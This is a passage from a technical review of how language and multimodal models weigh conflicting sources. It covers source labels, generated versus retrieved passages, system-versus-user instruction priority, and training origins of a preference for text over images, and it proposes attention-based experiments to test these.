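Khan and colleagues compared choices without recording attention weights. The weights might explain little here anyway, because two outlets differ mostly in what the model has learned about them, and this can enter through the value vectors of the label's tokens. A useful experiment would replace the value vectors of one outlet's tokens with those of another while holding the attention weights fixed.

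Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented both the facts and the sources, which removed the influence of real reputations. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product, and asked which value was correct. They measured the effect of a source by subtracting the probability of an answer without source labels from its probability with them. If the labels raise the probability of table A's answer from 50 to 65 percent, the preference for A's source is 15 points.

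Schuster and colleagues found that models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. They showed the models every pair of tables in both orders. Models with a stronger position bias tended to have weaker source preferences (a rank correlation of −0.4), so a preference for one position can partly hide a preference for a source.

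Repeating a table affected the models' preferences much more than attributing it to more people. Showing the social media user's table twice shifted the average preference by 30 points, enough to reverse the ranking so that all models favoured it over the government's table. Two copies from two different users shifted the preference by 34 points. When one table named both users as its source, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's table.

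Schuster and colleagues measured answer probabilities and did not analyse attention, but attention could offer a simple explanation for the effect of repetition. If a head gives two tables equal weight, adding a copy of one raises that table's share from 1/2 to 2/3, provided the scores stay the same. Adding a second name to the label hardly changes the shares. To test this explanation, one could subtract $\log 2$ from the scores of all tokens in both copies before the softmax, so that together they receive the same weight as a single table. If the models returned to their original preferences, the extra attention would be responsible for the effect. If they did not, the cause would be something else, such as later copies drawing on earlier ones.

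### Machine-written passages

Some systems let a language model write a background passage before it answers and combine this passage with one retrieved from Wikipedia. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested which of the two the model follows. It used only questions for which one passage led to the correct answer and the other to a wrong one, and kept the passages similar in length. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset, GPT-4 answered 91.3 percent correctly when only the machine-written passage was right and 17.7 percent when only the retrieved passage was right.

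The study measures the preference by

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{gen}}-\rho_{\text{ret}}}{\rho_{\text{gen}}+\rho_{\text{ret}}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{gen}}$ and $\rho_{\text{ret}}$ are the percentages of answers that match the generated and the retrieved passage. A value of 1 means that the model always follows the generated passage, and −1 means that it always follows the retrieved one.

Models might favour these passages for agreeing with their stored knowledge. The study tested this on questions for which the stored answer differed from both passages. GPT-3.5 still followed its own wrong passage in 67.8 percent of cases and the correct retrieved one in 12.9 percent, which gives a value of 0.68. Agreement with the stored answer is therefore not the main cause.

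Two other features of the generated passages explain more of the preference. The passages resembled the question more closely than retrieved ones did, and the preference was stronger where this difference was larger. Generated passages were also complete, whereas retrieval systems cut articles into pieces of fixed length. When the study used generated passages cut from longer texts, the preference value fell from 0.75 to 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.22 for Llama2-13B. Cutting only at the end of a sentence made little difference, so the loss of meaning seems to matter more than broken sentences.

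*Blinded by Generated Contexts* compares answers and the wording of passages but does not examine attention. A passage's similarity to the question could plausibly influence the model's choice through attention, since a head's weights depend on how well queries match keys. But a passage that repeats the question's wording may also state the answer more directly, which would favor it even if both passages received equal attention. Outside researchers cannot read the GPT models' attention weights. In Llama2, they could calibrate attention for position and test whether it predicts which passage the model chooses when both are equally similar to the question.

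### System and user instructions

Instructions can also conflict. A developer's system message might require answers in English while the user asks for French. Developers usually want the system message to take priority, a ranking known as the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) explains that tests of this hierarchy measure which instruction prevails, while ordinary instruction-following tests measure whether a model obeys a single instruction.

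*Control Illusion* (2025) first tests each instruction alone. It then puts both in the user's message to see which one the model favours when neither has priority, and finally moves one to the system message. *IHEval* (2025) also covers earlier conversation and tool output. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), models do much worse on IHEval when instructions conflict, and stating the hierarchy in the prompt helps little. These tests measure behaviour and do not use attention weights.

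Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, examined a model using simple classifiers, estimates of how its components affect the output, and vectors added during the run. Signals of a conflict appeared early and were stronger for conflicts between system and user than for those involving social cues such as authority or consensus, but the model consistently resolved only the social conflicts. A model can therefore contain a signal that two instructions conflict without giving priority to the right one. The added vectors made the model follow instructions more closely, whoever gave them. None of these methods tests whether attention to the system message decides which instruction prevails.

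The closest test of attention is InstABoost, which increases attention to instructions while the model generates text. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* reports that InstABoost improves instruction following but does not guarantee the correct order of priority. One possible reason is that if a boost multiplies the weights on two competing instructions by the same factor, their ratio within a head does not change. Boosting only the system message would change the ratio, but then the experimenter has already chosen which instruction should take priority.

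The system message normally comes first, so measuring attention to the system and user messages cannot separate the effect of a message's role from the effect of its position. An experiment could keep the order and wording fixed and change only the markers that identify each message as system or user. If attention and the answer both changed, holding the attention weights at their earlier values would show whether the answer depended on them.

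## Where a preference comes from in training

If an attention head gives a sentence four times as much weight as a picture, the imbalance itself needs explaining. The head computes its weights from queries and keys, which are produced by matrices learned in training. To explain where the preference came from, we need to find what in the training made this head, or another part of the model, favour the sentence.

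The position paper *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias* (2025) lists several possible causes of a modality preference: unbalanced training data, components of unequal strength, training objectives that do not encourage a model to combine its inputs, and modalities that the model learns at different speeds. It argues for these causes but does not isolate them. Other researchers have measured or changed some of them one at a time.

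### Separate clusters of keys

In *MaLoRA*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) trace the preference for text to the keys. Image and text tokens pass through the same key matrix, but their keys form separate clusters. They argue that queries, shaped mostly by language training, match the text keys better, so text tokens get higher attention scores.

They measure the separation by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of vectors through a similarity function $k$. In the usual form, $k$ is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. If $a$ and $a'$ are random image keys and $b$ and $b'$ random text keys, then

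$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

If the average similarity is 0.8 within each modality and 0.33 between them, the MMD is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2(0.33) = 0.94. If all three averages are equal, it is zero. In the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, image and text keys form clearly distinct clusters. On questions from MMBench, the reported MMD between them was 0.94, compared with 0.01 between two halves of the image keys and 0.02 between two halves of the text keys.

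However, the MMD stays the same if the two sets trade places, so it cannot show which modality a head favours. That depends on the query $q$. If $\mu_{\text{text}}$ and $\mu_{\text{image}}$ are the average keys, the average text score exceeds the average image score by

$$\frac{q\cdot(\mu_{\text{text}}-\mu_{\text{image}})}{\sqrt d}$$

Suppose the image keys lie near (2, 0) and the text keys near (0, 2). The query (0, 3) has a dot product of about 6 with the text keys and about 0 with the image keys. The query (3, 0) reverses these values, and (3, 3) gives about 6 for both. The keys are the same in all three cases, so the MMD is too.

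For a head to select between modalities, image and text keys must be somewhat separated. If the keys had the same distribution, every query would give image and text tokens the same average attention, apart from effects of position. Lietzow and colleagues found heads in Qwen2.5-VL that shift their attention from image to text when the question changes, which would hardly be possible without some separation.

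The separation also changes with depth in a way that fits the hypothesis poorly. These are the MMD values on MMBench before fine-tuning:

| Model | Layer 1 | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

If separation drew attention away from images, images should receive the least attention relative to text in the early layers. The attention shares in *When Language Overrules* imply the reverse for LLaVA-1.5-7B. An average text token received about as much attention as an average image token in the first two layers, but 12 times as much in the last two. That study used another benchmark, and MMD values from different layers may not be strictly comparable. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a second measure of separation, was as high in Qwen3-VL's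 late layer as in its early one. Still, the size of the gap between keys is evidently a poor predictor of how much attention images receive. Measuring the query–key scores would test the hypothesis directly, but Zheng, Wu and colleagues report only the keys and the resulting attention.

### Fine-tuning the keys

They also tried to narrow the gap with MaLoRA, a variant of LoRA. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it freezes a model's matrices and trains only small additions to them. MaLoRA trains two additions to the key matrix, one for image tokens and one for text tokens, and a gate that mixes them for each token. Three extra terms in the training objective reduce the MMD between the modalities, preserve the relative arrangement of the image keys, and train the gate to identify each token's modality.

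On 14 benchmarks and three models, MaLoRA equalled or outperformed plain LoRA every time. The MMD in the early layer fell by only 0.03 to 0.18, so most of the separation remained. Accuracy on WeMath, a set of mathematical problems with pictures, shows what each term contributed:

| Extra training terms | LLaVA-1.5-7B (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain LoRA) | 35.00 | 68.10 |
| Gate | 36.78 | 69.88 |
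| MMD | 36.67 | 68.16 |
| Gate and MMD | 36.61 | 70.00 |
| All three | 36.84 | 70.75 |

The gate term alone produced nearly all of the gain in LLaVA and two thirds of it in Qwen3-VL, although it does not require image and text keys to move closer together. Adding the MMD term changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points in either model. Adjusting keys separately for each modality may therefore matter more than aligning them. MaLoRA also trains slightly more parameters than plain LoRA, and the paper mentions a control with equal numbers of parameters but reports no results for it.

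A search over settings for Qwen3-VL supports the same conclusion. All 27 settings scored higher on the MMStar benchmark than plain LoRA, which scored 70.3 percent. But increasing the weight of the MMD term sixfold raised the average score only from 72.7 to 73.3 percent, a difference of about two questions if the test set has 300, as the data split suggests.

After fine-tuning with MaLoRA, text tokens attended more to images in most layers than they did in the original model. Plain LoRA might have had the same effect, since the training tasks require looking at pictures. The evidence on preference is also thin. MaLoRA outperformed plain LoRA by less than 1 point when irrelevant text accompanied photographs or scanned documents. Irrelevant text can distract a model, but it doesn't contain a competing answer, so the test does not show which source the model would follow if the text and image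 conflicted.

### Conflicts in the training data

Zhang, Ma and colleagues changed the training data instead. The models in their benchmark share the same three-part design, so they suspected that differences in preference came mainly from the data and the size of the language model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on data with growing shares of conflicts between picture and text, with the correct answer always in the source that the model had not favoured. The Vision Ratio (the percentage of consistent answers that follow the picture) moved further as the share of conflicts grew. It also moved further in the 7B Qwen model than in the 3B one, which the team takes as a sign that larger language models adapt more easily, though a single pair of models is weak support for that.

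The experiment shows that data can change a finished model's preference. It doesn't show that data created the original preference, because a model taught to prefer pictures would learn this regardless of why it had preferred text. It also doesn't show that the change passed through attention, because the Vision Ratio would rise just the same if the model learned to follow the picture by strengthening the values of image tokens or by changing its MLPs.

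Ordinary training data probably contain few such conflicts. Zhang, Ma and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model can solve many multimodal training examples from one modality alone, which encourages it to rely on that modality. If a caption already gives the answer, a model that ignores the picture makes no error, so training does not correct it. Testing whether the preference originates this way would require varying the share of examples solvable from one modality, starting at the beginning of multimodal training.

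### Training targets for image tokens

Multimodal models usually learn by predicting the next text token. An image token affects the training loss only if it helps predict a word, and no target specifies what the model should represent at the image's own positions. *Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this asymmetry leads models to discard visual information. As evidence, it reports that the vectors of image tokens become more alike in deeper layers.

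LaVer, a proposed remedy, hides some of the image tokens and trains the model to reconstruct them. A second copy of the model, whose parameters are a running average of the first copy's, receives the whole image and provides the reconstruction targets. A penalty prevents the model from simplifying the task by making all image tokens alike. LaVer also lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions and encodes their positions in two dimensions.

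The team trained models with and without LaVer from the same components and data, which comes closer to a controlled test of where a preference originates than fine-tuning a finished multimodal model does. With SigLIP 2 as the image encoder, LaVer raised the average over 17 benchmarks from 55.7 to 57.9 percent, and image tokens received more attention. The architectural changes to attention and position encoding alone raised the average to 56.4 percent, and the new training objective added about 1.4 points more. With CLIP as the encoder, the objective added 1.3 points.

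Reconstruction without the penalty lowered the average to 53.8 percent, below the ordinary model, because the image tokens became too similar. Extra supervision for images therefore does not guarantee that a model will use them better. The attention comparison is between the ordinary model and the full method, so it does not separate the effects of the new objective from those of the new attention pattern. More distinct image vectors also change both keys and values, and better values could improve the answers even if the attention weights stayed the same.

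The benchmarks mostly measure accuracy rather than preference. HallusionBench and POPE come closest to measuring preference, because they test whether a model reports things that the image does not show. Scores on both rose only slightly with SigLIP 2, from 69.0 to 70.3 percent on HallusionBench and from 90.9 to 91.2 percent on POPE. A conflict test on both sets of models would show whether the missing image targets contribute to a preference for text.

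### Learning to use the requested source

Fine-tuning can change both a model's answers and its attention. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) built MMA-Bench from 658 short videos in which a visible object makes a sound. They made a conflicting version of each video by swapping its soundtrack, for example pairing a video of church bells with the sound of a barking dog. For each clip, the model answers separate questions about what is visible and what is audible.

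In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 13,277 similar clips, of which only 1,207 had matching picture and sound. The correct answer for a conflicting clip depends on the question, so the model could not succeed by always following one modality.

| Question and clip | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| What is visible, matching sound | 76.7 | 94.7 |
| What is visible, conflicting sound | 58.7 | 94.4 |
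| What is audible, matching picture | 46.6 | 88.1 |
| What is audible, conflicting picture | 25.2 | 79.8 |

Some of this improvement comes from general practice at the task, since accuracy also rose on matching clips. But the accuracy lost when sound and picture conflicted also shrank, from 18 points to almost nothing for visual questions and from 21 to 8 points for audio questions. The model also answered from the wrong source less often. With the sound removed, it had still named the sound correctly in 54.4 percent of cases, presumably from the picture, and this fell to 16.2 percent.

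Chen and colleagues excluded attention to text tokens and calculated the shares of the remaining attention that went to video and audio. They compared the video's share for visual and audio questions using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. For example, if the video's average share is 0.60 for visual questions and 0.50 for audio questions, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.10, then $d$ is 1. These differences were larger after training, especially in deeper layers. The team attributes the improvement to this stronger shift in attention.

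But the training changed the linear matrices in both the attention and feed-forward parts of the model, so the better answers and the larger shifts in attention could be separate effects of the training. Rerunning the trained model with the original model's attention weights would show how much of the improvement depends on the shifts in attention.

A false caption cut the original model's accuracy on visual questions to 37.8 percent. After training, accuracy with a false caption was 91.9 percent, although none of the training clips had one. On audio questions with a false caption, accuracy reached only 28.6 percent. Text tokens received 81 percent of all attention before training, but this attention measure leaves them out, so it cannot show whether the trained model attends to captions less or merely makes less use of them.

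Before concluding that the original weakness came from training data in which picture and sound nearly always agree, one would have to train another copy of the model on an equal number of clips where they match. If that copy improved as much on clips where they conflict, practice at naming sights and sounds would be the better explanation.

### Expectations from language training

A model may also prefer text because its language training makes one word very likely before it uses the picture. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, using captions with a missing word. In their example, the picture shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. The caption reads "Some women are playing _ on the beach", and the text alone suggests "volleyball".

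They define the strength of the linguistic prior as

$$p_{\text{ling}}=\frac{P(\hat w)}{P(\hat w)+P(w^{\text{gold}})}$$

where $\hat w$ is the model's answer from the text alone, $w^{\text{gold}}$ is the correct word, and both probabilities come from the text-only run. If "volleyball" has a probability of 0.60 and "soccer" 0.02, the prior is 0.97. Human annotators also determined coverage, the share of the relevant visual details that the caption already mentions. A logistic regression then related both quantities to whether the model, now with the picture, completed each of 2,839 captions correctly.

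| Model | Coefficient for coverage | Coefficient for linguistic prior |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.409 | −1.740 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.209 | −1.910 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.080 (not significant) | −1.609 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 1.165 | −3.012 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 1.082 | −3.713 |

If the regression uses the score as defined, a coefficient of −1.740 means that raising the prior from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{-0.87}$, or 0.42. The largest coefficient gives a factor of 0.16.

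These associations are weaker evidence than they seem. When the text alone yields the correct word, $\hat w$ and $w^{\text{gold}}$ are the same and the prior is exactly 0.5. A model that ignored every picture would be right on these captions and wrong on the rest. Because the prior is usually higher on the rest, this model would also have a negative coefficient. The regression therefore does not separate captions that are easy to complete without the picture from captions on which an expectation overrides the picture.

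Fang and colleagues come closer to the second case by selecting items on which a model answered simpler questions about the picture correctly, such as whether the women are playing soccer. On these items, all five models were less accurate at completing captions when the prior was at least 0.99, by 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The largest difference, in the smaller LLaVA-OneVision model, reflects about ten errors in 99 high-prior captions and one in 43 lower-prior captions, which could be due to chance. Fang and colleagues also reworded captions to weaken the prior while keeping the visual details, for example by changing "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her", and found cases in which this changed the answer. They present these as proof that such cases exist, not as an estimate of their frequency, and acknowledge that the new wording may matter for other reasons.

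Many failures seem to begin earlier, when the model interprets the picture. Models had rejected the corresponding false statement about the picture in only 16 to 30 percent of cases where they kept a wrong text-based answer, compared with 53 to 61 percent of cases where they corrected it. So a strong expectation is at most part of the explanation for these errors.

Two models with identical attention weights could still give different answers if language training made one of them favor "volleyball" more strongly, because such an expectation does not have to pass through attention.

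### How several causes produce the same weights

The candidate origins are not exclusive, and the way training adjusts attention shows how they can combine. Let $y$ be a head's output, $f(x_j)$ the transformed value of token $j$ and $g$ the gradient of the training loss with respect to $y$, which indicates how a change in the output would affect the error. Differentiating the softmax shows that training pushes the token's score in proportion to

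$$-\alpha_j\; g\cdot\bigl(f(x_j)-y\bigr)$$

The score rises if moving the output towards that token's value would reduce the error. Earlier language training and the geometry of the keys determine the starting weight $\alpha_j$, while the image encoder and the connector shape the value $f(x_j)$. The data and the objective determine $g$, which indicates whether text or image would have helped. The linguistic prior also affects $g$, because a model that can already predict the next word from the text makes little error and so learns little about the picture.

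An imbalance in the starting attention weights can persist through training. With one image token of weight $p$ and one text token of weight $1-p$, the gradient on the image token's attention score is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 at equal weights but 0.0099 if the image starts with 1 percent, so training initially corrects the score about 25 times more slowly. The order of training could therefore have a lasting effect even if later data favoured neither source.

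In the end, all these influences appear only as a difference between attention scores. If the text token has four times the weight of the image token, its score is higher by $\log 4$, or about 1.39. This difference would be the same whether it came from queries inherited from language training, reliable captions, uninformative image vectors or easily guessed words.

### Training runs that would separate the causes

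Telling the causes apart requires sets of models that differ in one factor and share everything else, including the amount of data and computation.

| Possible origin | Difference between the runs | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Language training before images | Text first, or text and images mixed from the start | The mixed run has a weaker preference for text |
| Reliable captions | 1 or 30 percent of training captions contradict the picture | More false captions weaken the preference for text |
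| No targets for image tokens | With or without reconstruction, using the same attention pattern | Reconstruction shifts answers towards the picture |
| Separate keys | A term that aligns image with text keys, or one that aligns two random groups of tokens | Only the image–text term changes the preference |
| Linguistic priors | Text in which strawberries are nearly always red, or equally often blue | The preference changes mainly for strawberries |

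Each condition would need several runs, since Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the random starting point alone can change a classifier's attention weights considerably. Varying two factors together would also help, because reliable captions might produce a strong preference only in a model that already handles text well.

Experimenters would save each model at regular intervals during training and test every saved version on conflicts with matched relative uncertainty, so that a growing ability to read pictures is not mistaken for a change in preference. They would also record the query–key scores and attention weights of individual heads. If the preference for text appeared before the attention weights changed, the change in weights could not have caused it.

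If the attention weights and the preference changed together during training, an intervention could separate them. The experimenter would run a later version of the model with the attention weights that an earlier version assigns to the same prompt. If the earlier preference returned, the change in attention weights would be responsible for much of the change in behaviour. If the later preference remained, training must have established it through values, MLPs or other parts of the model. Either way, the experimenter would still need the matched runs to identify what in the training caused the change. The LaVer paper already has part of this design. It compares models trained from the same components on the same data, and repeats the comparison with language models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.
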